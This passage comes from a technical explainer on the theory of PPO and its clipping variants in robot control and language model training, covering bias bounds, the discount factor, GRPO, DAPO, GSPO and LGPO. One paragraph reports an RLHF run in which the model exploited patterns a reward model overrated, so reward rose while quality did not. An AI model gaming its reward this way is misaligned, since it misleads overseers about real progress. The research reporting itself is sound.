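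PPO's gradient is then (0.124, 0), which has a cosine of 0.83 with the true gradient. It misses the second component but still points uphill.

An imperfect critic adds bias even on the first step. If the GAE parameter $\lambda$ is 0 and the critic values the second decision at 0.8 instead of 0.5, PPO overestimates the benefit of continuing. At $\lambda=1$, the critic's errors add no bias. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives the total weight that GAE gives to the critic's predictions for later states. In long episodes, this weight is $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. With a discount of 0.99, it is 0.99 at $\lambda=0$ and 0.83 at the usual $\lambda$ of 0.95. The higher $\lambda$ spreads the weight over many later states, so it helps most when the critic's errors there differ and partly cancel.

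Accepting some of this bias can be worthwhile if it reduces noise. GAE is a weighted mixture of estimates that look one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on. Döring and colleagues noticed that near the end of a rollout, the longest available estimate gets all the weight meant for longer ones. With ten steps left and $\lambda=0.95$, its share is 63%. Their correction spreads the weight over the available estimates and reduces this share to 8%, which makes the advantages less noisy but more dependent on the critic. Over 20 seeds on LunarLander, PPO learned substantially faster with the correction. They suggest that lower noise is the reason, though the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

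### The ignored discount factor

The exact gradient of discounted reward applies the discount twice. It gives later rewards less weight within each advantage, and it multiplies the whole contribution of step $t$ by $\gamma^t$. Most implementations leave out the $\gamma^t$. With a discount of 0.99, including it would give an action at step 500 only 0.7% of the weight of the first action, so a walking robot would learn very little from the later part of an episode. *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning* (2023) gives stability and lower variance as the reasons for leaving it out, and notes that doing so loses the guarantees of stochastic gradient methods.

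Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, reviewed eight popular algorithms, including PPO and TRPO. All eight omitted the factor, and only one of the eight papers acknowledged it. They also proved that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function. Their example has the same structure as the two-decision game. Without the outer factor, the update is

$$F=\big(\gamma\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2,\;\; p_1\,p_2(1-p_2)\big)$$

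If $F$ were the gradient of some objective, the derivative of its first component with respect to the second logit would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to the first logit. They differ by $(1-\gamma)\,p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)$, which is positive whenever the discount $\gamma$ is below 1, so in that case $F$ is not the gradient of any objective.

In another of their examples, the update leads to the worst possible policy. A single parameter sets the probability $p$ of action 1 in every state, and the discount is 0. In the first state, the reward is 1 for action 1 and −1 for action 2. In the second state, action 1 gives −2 and then leads to a reward of 100, while action 2 gives 2 and then leads to a reward of −100. Always taking action 1 gives both a higher first reward and a higher total reward. With a discount of 0, each advantage includes only the next reward, so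 the first state contributes $+2p(1-p)$ to the update and the second contributes $-4p(1-p)$. The sum is always negative, so $p$ falls toward 0. The missing factor would have given the second state zero weight.

A discount of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas note that similar examples exist at 0.99 in long tasks. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) shows that the bias, measured against the gradient of undiscounted reward, is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$. It disappears at a discount of 1, so GRPO and RLOO, which use no discount, don't have it. On a fixed batch, PPO's surrogate is a real objective with its own gradient, but across successive batches the updates need not climb any single function.

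Döring and colleagues keep the factor in their analysis and regard omitting it as harmless. Long experience with PPO supports this view for common tasks, but the counterexample shows that it is not true in general. Nota and Thomas say that exactly why these methods work so well without the factor is still an open question.

### How large an error ascent can tolerate

Suppose an update moves the parameters by $\eta(\nabla J+b)$, where $b$ is the bias. If $J$ is smooth with constant $\beta$, as in the earlier improvement inequality, and the learning rate $\eta$ is at most $1/\beta$, Döring and colleagues show that

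$$J(\theta_{\text{new}})\;\ge\;J(\theta)+\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2-\frac{\eta}{2}\|b\|^2$$

Reward therefore rises whenever the bias is shorter than the true gradient, whatever direction the bias points in. A bias half as long as the gradient turns the step by at most 30 degrees, and the guaranteed gain is 75% of the gain guaranteed by an exact gradient. In the two-decision game, the combined bias is 60% as long as the gradient, so the guaranteed gain is 64% of the exact gradient's.

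The same inequality explains why biased training can stall. The gradient shrinks as the policy approaches a peak, so a bias of constant size eventually becomes as large as the gradient, and the inequality no longer guarantees improvement. It therefore matters which parts of PPO's bias an algorithm can keep small.

### Why the bias grows with distance

Döring and colleagues set the trust-region account aside and treat PPO as policy gradient ascent with reused data. Each batch begins with an ordinary policy gradient step. The later steps on the same batch need no new samples, but their directions are increasingly biased. If $g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})$ is the expected clipped surrogate gradient with exact advantages, their theorem states that

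$$\|\nabla J(\theta)-g(\theta,\theta_{\text{old}})\|\;\le\;R\,\|\theta-\theta_{\text{old}}\|$$

for a constant $R$ that depends on the task, the policy class and $\epsilon$. The proof has four steps:

1. The difference in expected reward between the new and old policies equals the sum of the old policy's advantages over the states and actions of the new policy. Differentiating this sum gives the true gradient. The unclipped surrogate uses the same advantages and action probabilities but takes its states from the old policy, so the whole error comes from the difference in visited states.
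2. In each state, the old advantages average to zero under the old policy, so their average under the new policy is small when the two policies are close. The difference between the states the two policies visit is small for the same reason. The surrogate's error is a product of these two small quantities. Differentiating the product leaves at least one of them in every term, so the gradient's error is proportional to the total variation distance between the policies.
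3. If the score, $\nabla\log\pi$, is never longer than some bound, the total variation distance grows at most in proportion to the distance between the parameters.
4. Clipping removes few samples when the policies are close. A total variation distance of 0.01 means that the ratios differ from 1 by 0.02 on average, so at most 10% of them can differ by more than 0.2. The error from clipping is therefore also proportional to the distance.

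The second step is closely related to the TRPO bound. The error in the surrogate's value is second order in the distance, so the error in its gradient is first order.

### How many steps to take on one batch

To see what this means for training, Döring and colleagues first assume that the algorithm can compute the surrogate gradient exactly. It takes $K$ steps on each of $B$ batches. The initial gap $\Delta_0$ is the difference between the best achievable reward and the starting reward, and $G$ is the largest possible length of the surrogate gradient. Then at some point during training,

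$$\|\nabla J\|^2\;\le\;\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta BK}+\frac{1}{6}\,\eta^2(K-1)(2K-1)\,R^2G^2$$

The first term is the error left by too little optimisation. Reward can't rise by more than $\Delta_0$ in total, so a long run of steps can't all have large gradients. The term shrinks with a higher learning rate, more batches or more steps per batch. The second term is the error caused by bias. After $e$ steps on a batch, the parameters have moved at most $\eta eG$, so the bias is at most $\eta eRG$. Squaring this bound and averaging it over the $K$ steps gives the term. It is zero when $K=1$, because every step is then an exact policy gradient step.

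With an initial gap of 1, a learning rate of 0.01, 1,000 batches and both constants equal to 1, the bound is:

| Steps per batch | Too little optimisation | Bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.023 |
| 14 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.328 | 0.330 |

Ten steps per batch reduce the bound almost ninefold without new samples. The bound is lowest at 14 or 15 steps and then rises as bias begins to dominate, but it stays at or below its one-step value up to 77 steps.

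A slightly looser version of the bound gives a formula for the best number of steps:

$$K^*=\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{3\Delta_0}{B\,R^2G^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

This is 14.4 in the example. Halving the learning rate doubles it to 28.8, so the product $\eta K$ stays at 0.144. The formula therefore fixes how far the policy can move before it needs new data, whether it takes a few large steps or many small ones. So although Döring and colleagues dropped the trust-region argument, their result still depends on staying close to the sampling policy, where the bias is small enough for gradient ascent to tolerate.

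Reuse mainly makes up for a learning rate that is too low. In the example, if $J$ were smooth enough to allow a learning rate of 0.144, a single step of that size per batch would give a bound of 0.014, which is better than the best result with reuse and involves no bias. Döring and colleagues point out that on a simple parabola, gradient ascent with the ideal learning rate reaches the top in one step, and further biased steps make the result worse. But nobody knows the ideal rate for a neural network policy, so training usually has to use small steps.

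Setting both constants to 1 keeps the example simple but is far from realistic. Döring and colleagues call the constants "huge". Under their formulas, for 1,000-step episodes with a discount of 0.99, $\epsilon=0.2$, and rewards and scores no larger than 1, $R$ is about 7.9 billion and $G$ about 20,000. Almost all of $R$ comes from the change in visited states, and clipping contributes only about 0.015% of it. With an initial gap of 100 and 1,000 batches, a second step on each batch would improve the bound only at learning rates below about $2\times10^{-10}$. The theorem explains why some reuse can help, but it can't be used to choose the number of epochs.

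### What changes with sampled gradients

Their main theorem covers sampled gradients and PPO's shuffled minibatches. Let $K$ now be the number of passes over a batch of $N$ samples, with $m$ minibatches per pass. In its simplest form, the bound on the expected squared gradient is

$$\frac{2\Delta_0}{\eta BKm}+c_1\eta^2K^2m^2+\frac{c_2\,\eta Km}{\epsilon}+\frac{12\sigma^2}{N}+12\,T^2\Pi^2\delta^2$$

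The first two terms correspond to those of the exact version. The third comes from clipping and grows as the clipping bound tightens. In the fourth, $\sigma^2$ measures the sampling noise. In the last, $\delta$ is the error in the advantage estimates, $T$ is the episode length and $\Pi$ is the largest score. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend on the task and the policy class.

Shuffling matters because each pass uses every sample exactly once. If the policy didn't change, the minibatch gradients in a pass would average to the full batch's gradient, so the noise from splitting the batch would cancel. The policy does change, and the proof bounds the effect by comparing each minibatch gradient with the gradient from the same samples at the start of the batch. This method comes from the theory of supervised learning.

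The last two terms remain however long training runs. This is reasonable for critic error, which does not average out when it repeats from update to update, but too pessimistic for sampling noise. The proof treats each batch's noise as bias, even though independent errors from different batches largely cancel when the learning rate is small.

The theorem's assumptions also exclude much of what people call PPO:

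- It assumes finite sets of states and actions and a bounded score. The normal distributions used for robot torques have scores that grow without limit as the action moves away from the mean.
- It assumes advantage estimates with bounded error and doesn't analyse how the critic learns.
- It covers plain gradient steps, whereas PPO usually uses Adam.
- It uses symmetric clipping, which removes every sample whose ratio is out of range, whatever its advantage.

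Döring and colleagues describe the last of these as a minor change, but a rule of this kind failed on all of Wang and colleagues' MuJoCo tasks. Symmetric clipping makes the proof easier because no remaining sample can have a ratio above $1+\epsilon$, which limits the length of every update.

A small gradient is also weak evidence that training has succeeded. The theorem guarantees only that training comes close to a stationary point, which could be a poor local peak or a plateau. For example, a language model that fails every problem has a gradient of zero, so it would satisfy the bound without learning anything.

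### Convergence with a learned critic

Su and colleagues removed two of these limitations by analysing PPO's actual clipping rule and a critic that learns alongside the policy. However, they assume that the average KL divergence from the sampling policy stays within a limit $\kappa$ at every update, which standard PPO does not enforce. They also assume that the critic can represent the true values, and they state that the result doesn't cover unrestricted neural networks.

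Part of their bound on the squared gradient comes from bias and does not vanish at a fixed $\kappa$. The change in visited states contributes a term proportional to $\kappa(1+\sqrt H)^2$, where $H$ is the episode length, and clipping contributes a term proportional to $\kappa(1+1/\epsilon)^2$ with the same constant. For 1,000-step episodes and $\epsilon=0.2$, the first term is about 30 times the second. For small changes, the KL divergence grows with the square of the distance, so a squared bias proportional to $\kappa$ means a bias proportional to distance. Both terms therefore agree with the result of Döring and colleagues.

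Lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the clipping term 3.4-fold if $\kappa$ stays the same. A tighter clipping bound removes more of the gradient, so it helps only if it also keeps the policy closer. Su and colleagues caution that this is a property of their upper bound and that the actual bias may behave differently. Still, in their analysis, keeping the policy close limits every source of bias that grows during reuse, including clipping.

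The critic's learning speed also matters, because the policy's updates depend on the critic and each update changes the values the critic must predict. The guarantee requires the policy to learn slowly enough relative to the critic, except at $\lambda=1$, where the critic's errors no longer bias the policy. In a small test on an eight-step task with 64 updates per batch, the interaction between critic error and clipping was about five times larger with a slow critic than with a fast one. With 16 updates per batch, clipping never took effect.

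*Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, for a PPO variant used to plan control actions, the squared gradient falls in inverse proportion to the number of iterations when expectations are exact, without any hard limit on how far each update moves. The proof uses a small neighbourhood of the current policy only to show that it contains an improvement, and the algorithm may move further if that raises the clipped objective more. This is the best theoretical support for clipping without a separate trust region, but it requires each iteration to maximise the clipped objective fully or at least improve it by a set amount, which PPO's few noisy gradient steps do not guarantee.

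### The sign of the advantage

Huang, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality*, focus on errors in the advantages rather than on distance. (The first author is not the Huang of the catalogue of implementation details.) They build on the observation that PPO's clipped objective is a form of hinge loss, which is common in classification. Each sample's term can be written as

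$$\min\big(w\hat A,\ \hat A+\epsilon|\hat A|\big)=\hat A+\epsilon|\hat A|-|\hat A|\,\max\big(0,\ \epsilon-\mathrm{sign}(\hat A)(w-1)\big)$$

The last part is the hinge loss. The sign of the advantage is the label, which determines whether the action should become more or less likely. The size of the advantage is the sample's weight, and $\epsilon$ is the margin beyond which the loss is zero.

On this view, PPO can tolerate errors in the advantages as long as most of the signs are right. Huang and colleagues argue that a good value estimate gets the sign wrong mainly when the true advantage is near zero, and such samples have little weight. This holds for an accurate critic, but real critics can be much less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues found value errors of about 50%. An advantage is usually a small difference between large values, so its sign can be wrong even when its estimated size is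 large.

Huang and colleagues then prove that a PPO variant approaches the globally best policy, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ iterations. This is a much stronger result than convergence to a stationary point, but the variant is further from ordinary PPO. It computes an improved target policy directly as action probabilities, then fits a very wide two-layer network to it. It also assumes a finite set of actions and draws some of its training actions from a uniform policy.

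The clipping bound affects only the constant in this rate. It determines how many inner updates count for each action, but not their size. However, the result depends on very small steps. The fastest rate uses an inner step size of $1/\sqrt T$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 iterations. With ten inner steps and advantages between −1 and 1, no ratio in the target policy can move more than about 11% from 1, so a clipping bound of 0.2 would never take effect. The theorem therefore supports the view that small steps can have the effect usually credited to clipping. It doesn't show what clipping does when ratios reach 4, as they do in real PPO runs.

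Their experiments suggest that the exact form of the ratio also isn't critical. They replaced $w-1$ in the hinge loss with the difference between the two probabilities, the difference between their logarithms, or $\sqrt w-1$. On small Atari-style games and simple control tasks, these versions performed about as well as or better than the standard baselines A2C and Rainbow.

### Separating the two roles of the old policy

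None of these proofs shows how much bias PPO tolerates in practice. Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, tested this by separating two roles of the old policy. One is to correct for sampling, which requires the behaviour policy, the one that collected the data. The other is to limit how fast the policy changes, for which any recent policy will do. They call this the proximal policy. Their decoupled objective is

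$$\hat{\mathbb E}_t\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{prox}}}{\pi_{\text{behav}}}\,\min\big(u_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(u_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big)\right],\qquad u_t=\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{prox}}}$$

Suppose a good action had probability 0.5 under the older policy that collected the data, had 0.6 under a recent policy, and has 0.65 now. Standard PPO clips the sample because the ratio of 0.65 to 0.5 is 1.3. The decoupled objective clips based on the ratio to the recent policy, which is only 1.08, so the sample keeps its gradient. The factor in front, 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, restores the correct weight of 1.3.

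Hilton and colleagues delayed the use of data by a fixed number of iterations, each with 65,536 environment steps, and trained on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark with four seeds. The results depended strongly on which policy filled each role:

| Policy used to correct for sampling | Policy used to limit updates | Result with delayed data |
|---|---|---|
| Recent | Recent | Highly unstable even with short delays |
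| Behaviour | Behaviour | Slower learning with short delays, but more stable with very long ones |
| Behaviour | Recent | Little loss up to a delay of about 8 iterations |

Gradient ascent does not tolerate every bias. In the first row, using the wrong policy in the importance ratio quickly ruined training. In the last row, the ratio was correct for each action, but PPO ignored the change in visited states. Training still worked with data more than 500,000 environment steps old, so ignoring that change did little harm on these games, even though it accounts for most of $R$ in the worst-case theory. This tolerance may not carry over to other settings, since Xu and colleagues saw GRPO collapse with responses only 8 updates old.

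Hilton and colleagues, who include PPO's first author, conclude from the experiment that the usual trust-region justification is subtly flawed, because what matters is closeness to some recent policy rather than to the behaviour policy, which collected the data. They suggest viewing PPO as a natural policy gradient method, which looks for the greatest improvement per unit of change in the policy. With very long delays, however, staying close to the behaviour policy did help, as one would expect if the bias grows with distance from it.

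This distinction also explains why PPO is sensitive to batch size. An algorithm is batch size-invariant if adjusting its other settings can compensate for a change in batch size, so that it learns equally well from the same number of samples. PPO lacks this property because it replaces the old policy more often when batches are smaller, which loosens the limit on how fast the policy can change. Hilton and colleagues fixed this by using a moving average of recent policy weights as the proximal policy, and adjusting the average to keep its age in environment steps constant.

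They also had to adjust Adam's step size. When noise dominates, a batch $c$ times smaller gives a gradient about $\sqrt c$ times longer. Adam divides by that length, so each step contains $\sqrt c$ times less signal, but the same number of samples gives $c$ times as many steps. Dividing the step size by $\sqrt c$ restores the original progress per sample.

With these and two other adjustments, Hilton and colleagues reduced the number of parallel environments from 256 to 1 in Phasic Policy Gradient, a PPO-based algorithm with a separate phase for training the value function. The final normalised score differed by only 0.052 between the largest and smallest batches, and by 0.019 without one outlier game. The step size and the age of the proximal policy both limit how fast the policy changes. Removing the step-size adjustment did the most harm and made training highly unstable at the smallest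 batch sizes, while leaving the age unadjusted had only a small effect. Hilton and colleagues therefore call the learning rate by far the most important setting to tune. They treat clipping of well over 10% of ratios with one epoch, or 20% with several, as a sign that the learning rate is too high.

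## Which parts of PPO matter when training language models

Clipping is usually rare in language model training, and early experiments suggested that PPO didn't need it. Later experiments found that a rule can determine whether a run collapses even if it affects few tokens.

### How the setting differs from robot control

Reinforcement learning on a language model starts from a pretrained model, rather than from random weights as a robot policy does. The pretrained model already gives most of its probability to a few sensible next tokens. The reward usually comes once, for the finished response, and the next state is the text so far plus the new token. Training also reuses data less than in robotics, often with only one to four updates per batch.

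These conditions keep the token ratios close to 1. In the earlier robot example, PPO makes 400 updates per batch using Adam at a learning rate of 0.0003, which can move a weight by about 0.12. Four updates at 0.000001, a common rate for language models, can move it by only 0.000004. The comparison is rough, because small changes to billions of weights add up.

High probabilities also leave the ratios little room to rise. A token with probability 0.9 can't have a ratio above 1.11, and with $\epsilon=0.2$ no token with a probability above 0.83 can exceed the upper bound. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) says that ratios commonly stay within the clipping range, and drops clipping from its gradient formula on that assumption.

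Small changes in token ratios can still hide a large change in the response, because the exact importance weight multiplies them all. If an update makes each of 1,000 tokens 0.1% more likely, the whole response becomes 2.7 times as likely, but PPO and GRPO weight each token's gradient by only 1.001. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show when this shortcut works. They write each ratio as $1+\delta_t$ and use

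$$\prod_t(1+\delta_t)\approx 1+\sum_t\delta_t$$

The right-hand side, which leads to the token-level objective, is accurate only when the policy is close to the one that sampled the responses. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.01% more likely, the exact weight is 1.105, so treating it as 1 causes a much smaller error than it would after a larger change. Long responses therefore need a policy very close to the sampling one, even if no token comes near its clipping bound.

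### Clipping in early work on human feedback

The first large use of PPO on language models was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on people's preferences scores the responses. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) tested PPO's components one by one on a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Changing the clipping bound had little effect, and no setting of it made training stable.

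With ordinary PPO, the reward kept rising, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the responses better. The responses grew longer and more predictable because the model had found patterns that the reward model overrated. PPO's clipping is poorly suited to preventing this, because it limits the change within each batch, and these patterns can build up over many batches. A KL penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it. The final recipe combined this penalty with normalised and clipped rewards, a pretrained critic and several other techniques, and training stayed stable for 10,000 steps.

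Ahmadian and colleagues went further and argued that PPO is the wrong tool for RLHF. In their runs, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and turning it off raised reward slightly if anything. They also varied the GAE parameter $\lambda$. Reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0, so the critic's bias did more harm than the noise it removed. They then compared whole methods by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to a reference response:

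| | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Plain policy gradient with a critic | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE with a moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

The table does not isolate the effect of clipping, because the plain policy gradient also has no importance ratio and sets $\lambda$ to 1, and RLOO samples more responses for each prompt. PPO's responses on the Llama dialogue task averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 39 for the plain policy gradient and 61 for RLOO, so the PPO run may have had another problem. All of these methods kept a KL penalty toward the starting model, which limited how far the policy could drift even without clipping.

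### Separating correction from clipping

Much recent training uses verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answer, and often omits the KL penalty. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, tested clipping in this setting. They start from the fact that the importance ratio does two jobs in the gradient of one token:

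$$\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}\cdot \hat A_t\cdot w_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

Multiplying by $w_t$ corrects for the fact that an older policy sampled the token. $w_t$ also determines the value of $\mathbf{1}_{\text{clip}}$, which is 0 for clipped tokens and 1 for all others. Either use of $w_t$ can be removed while keeping the other.

They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. Each batch had 128 prompts with eight responses each, and GRPO made two updates per batch without a KL penalty. Over 300 steps, removing the correction hardly affected stability and made learning only marginally worse. Removing clipping made training unstable.

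The first finding is expected when ratios are near 1. Without the correction, a token with a ratio of 1.03 gets a weight of 1, which changes its gradient by 3%. The second is more surprising. Every ratio is 1 at the first update on a batch, so clipping could act only on the second update, yet the run depended on it. The share of clipped tokens is therefore a poor measure of how much clipping matters.

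The result for the correction also held for DAPO and GSPO, two GRPO variants described below. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reports similar evidence from a 30-billion-parameter model, where the reward curves for GSPO with and without importance weights mostly overlap.

The result for clipping is less general. Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that does not divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. Its final reward on Countdown was 0.74 with both components, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Zhang, Kim and colleagues attribute this to the size of the updates. If one response in a group of eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65 in GRPO and 0.875 in Dr. GRPO.

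But Adam largely cancels any factor that scales every gradient equally, so the size of the advantages can't be the whole explanation. GRPO's extra weight on prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves may matter too, since Adam does not cancel it. The test also lasted only 300 steps, so clipping might still matter for Dr. GRPO in a longer run.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues also tried an objective modelled on GPG, which uses neither importance ratios nor clipping. Both runs collapsed within about 120 to 180 steps. A strong enough KL penalty stabilised training, which may help explain why Ahmadian and colleagues could remove clipping safely.

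### Collapse with one update per batch

With one update per batch, every ratio is 1 when the algorithm computes the gradient, so clipping never takes effect. In this setting, GRPO improved at first on Countdown, but it collapsed during an 800-step run and drifted far from its starting point. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics also got sharply worse late in training. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to the Countdown run did not prevent the collapse, and the reward fell to zero around step 900.

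This is awkward for the trust-region explanation. With one update per batch, the policy never moves away from the sampling policy before new data arrives, so there is no bias from reuse. Other possible causes remain:

- The learning rate may be too high for the noise in the gradient.
- GRPO's extra weight on very easy and very hard prompts may do harm.
- The software that samples responses may compute slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

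GRPO with two updates per batch avoided the collapse, so clipping seems to do something besides keeping the surrogate accurate. It may slow the tokens whose probabilities change fastest. If the first update raises a token's probability by more than 20%, the second update no longer pushes it up directly. This would slow the policy's drift over many batches, but nobody has tested the idea directly.

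Training with one update per batch does not always collapse. Li and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model this way with GRPO, and Xu and colleagues found that training was stable when the responses came from the current policy. Zheng, Lin and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, ran experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model that took hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. They found that with one update per batch, a plain policy gradient with importance correction was more stable than the alternatives.

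Apart from model size, their set-up differs from that of Zhang, Kim and colleagues in at least two relevant ways. They do not divide advantages by the standard deviation, and their importance correction also covers differences between the sampling and training software. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Both groups agree that clipping helps once GRPO-style training makes several updates per batch.

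### Likelihood gating

Zhang, Kim and colleagues propose a replacement for clipping that works even with one update per batch. Likelihood-Gated Policy Optimization (LGPO) ignores responses that the current policy already considers very likely. It computes a response's average log-probability per token,

$$\bar\ell_\theta(x,y)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

and drops the response if this exceeds −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.86. The remaining responses get an ordinary policy gradient without importance ratios.

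The motivation is a theorem about how much a policy must change when one outcome's probability changes. If an outcome with probability $p$ moves by a small amount $d$, and the others absorb the change in proportion to their own probabilities, the KL divergence is about

$$\frac{d^2}{2p(1-p)}$$

No other way of absorbing the change gives a smaller divergence. The same change in a token's probability produces 25 times as much KL divergence when that probability is 0.99 as when it is 0.5, so updates on very likely tokens look dangerous.

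However, a gradient step does not change every probability by the same amount, because a softmax is nearly flat when a probability is close to 1. If a step changes the outcome's logit by $u$, its probability $p$ changes by about $p(1-p)u$, and the KL divergence is about $p(1-p)u^2/2$. For the same $u$, the divergence is about 25 times smaller at $p = 0.99$ than at $p = 0.5$, the opposite of what the theorem suggests. Zhang, Kim and colleagues reply that Adam makes the size of updates largely independent of the size of the gradient, but Adam rescales each weight's gradient for a whole minibatch, not the gradient of each token. The evidence for the gate is therefore mainly experimental.

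In those experiments, LGPO stayed stable with one update per batch, where GRPO collapsed. With two or four updates, it performed about as well as GRPO. Average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were 26.0 for LGPO and 25.5 for GRPO with the 3-billion-parameter model, and 34.0 and 33.0 with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. An epoch took 2.85 hours with LGPO and 3.37 with GRPO, about 15% less time, because LGPO does not need to recompute probabilities under the old policy. The difference would be smaller compared with a system that reuses the probabilities from sampling.

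Several ablations support the choice of which responses to drop:

- Dropping responses at random, at the same rate, led to collapse within 100 steps.
- Dropping only the likely responses with positive advantages also led to collapse.
- Applying the gate only some of the time led to collapse too, and sooner when it applied less often.

The second result suggests that much of the danger comes from punishing responses the model is confident in. When a response fails, its negative advantage applies to every token, including correct steps the model had already learned. On Countdown, the gate removed 24.7% of tokens. Of these, 49% had zero advantage and would have contributed nothing, 45% had negative advantages, and only 6% had positive ones.

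The gate also worked when each batch was reused more. With 16 updates per batch, both methods were stable, but LGPO finished with a reward of 0.76 and GRPO with 0.66. However, training was sensitive to the gate's threshold. A looser threshold led to early collapse, and a tighter one discarded too much signal and eventually made training unstable too. All the models in these tests had 3 billion parameters or fewer.

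### Whether clipping is dispensable

These results limit the conclusion from robot control, where PPO without clipping learned well after careful tuning. Zhang, Kim and colleagues removed clipping without retuning anything, and kept the learning rate at 0.000001. Their experiment shows that GRPO needed clipping at that learning rate. A lower rate might have kept it stable without clipping, since the best learning rates without clipping on the robot tasks were several times lower than PPO's.

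The conflict with the RLHF studies is also smaller than it looks. Ahmadian and colleagues removed clipping but kept a KL penalty, and Zheng, Dou and colleagues found that the penalty kept training stable when clipping could not. The successful runs without clipping all had another restraint, such as a KL penalty, gentler advantages or a gate on likely responses. Training collapsed even with one update per batch, so staying close to the policy that sampled the latest batch is not enough. Something also has to limit harmful changes that accumulate over hundreds of batches.

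### Changed clipping rules

Several teams have kept PPO's clipping but changed which tokens or responses it affects. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses entropy collapse, in which the model's responses to a prompt become nearly identical. PPO bounds the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so with $\epsilon=0.2$ a token with probability 0.01 loses its upward gradient once it passes 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the bound. The tokens that hit the upper bound in DAPO's experiments had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO's Clip-Higher method raises the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28. It leaves the lower bound at 0.8, because loosening it would let training push the probabilities of rare tokens toward zero.

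DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 16 updates per batch, so clipping had more opportunity to act than in most language model runs. Its developers added their techniques one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition:

| Configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
| + a gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
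| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + replacing prompts whose responses are all right or all wrong | 50% |

Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points, though it also kept the responses more varied. The largest gain came from the last technique, which ensures that the responses to every prompt in the batch differ in reward, so the model can learn from each prompt. The gains may depend on the order in which the developers added the techniques.

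Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) clips whole responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, replace the token ratios with their geometric mean:

$$s_i(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens in the response. They use bounds of 0.9997 and 1.0004, which look extremely tight. But for a response of 1,000 tokens, the upper bound allows the whole response to become 1.49 times as likely. If 999 tokens keep their probabilities and one becomes 50% more likely, the response just passes the bound and all 1,000 tokens lose their gradients. GRPO would clip only that one token.

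In the experiments in "Group Sequence Policy Optimization", GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO but still learned faster. The paper concludes that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy, because a single sampled token can't correct for a change in the whole distribution of next tokens. This argument is not quite right, since single-sample weights can still be correct on average, and training averages over many tokens. GSPO's own ratio is not the exact importance weight either, and its clipping bounds are so narrow that the ratio is nearly always too close to 1 to change the gradient much. GSPO is therefore close to an uncorrected policy gradient that filters out some responses, which fits the finding that removing its importance weights makes little difference.

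*Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that GSPO assigns credit to individual tokens less precisely and that its conservative bounds can slow learning. The first point is only a limited criticism of GSPO in particular, because GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage.

CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its model *MiniMax-M1* (2025), keeps the gradients that PPO's clipping removes, so a rare but useful token can still contribute to training. *F-GRPO* (2026) describes CISPO as capping the importance ratio, treating the capped ratio as a constant, and multiplying it by the advantage and $\nabla\log\pi$. If a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 1.5 and the cap is 1.28, PPO's clipping would give it no gradient, but CISPO still raises its probability with a weight of 1.28.

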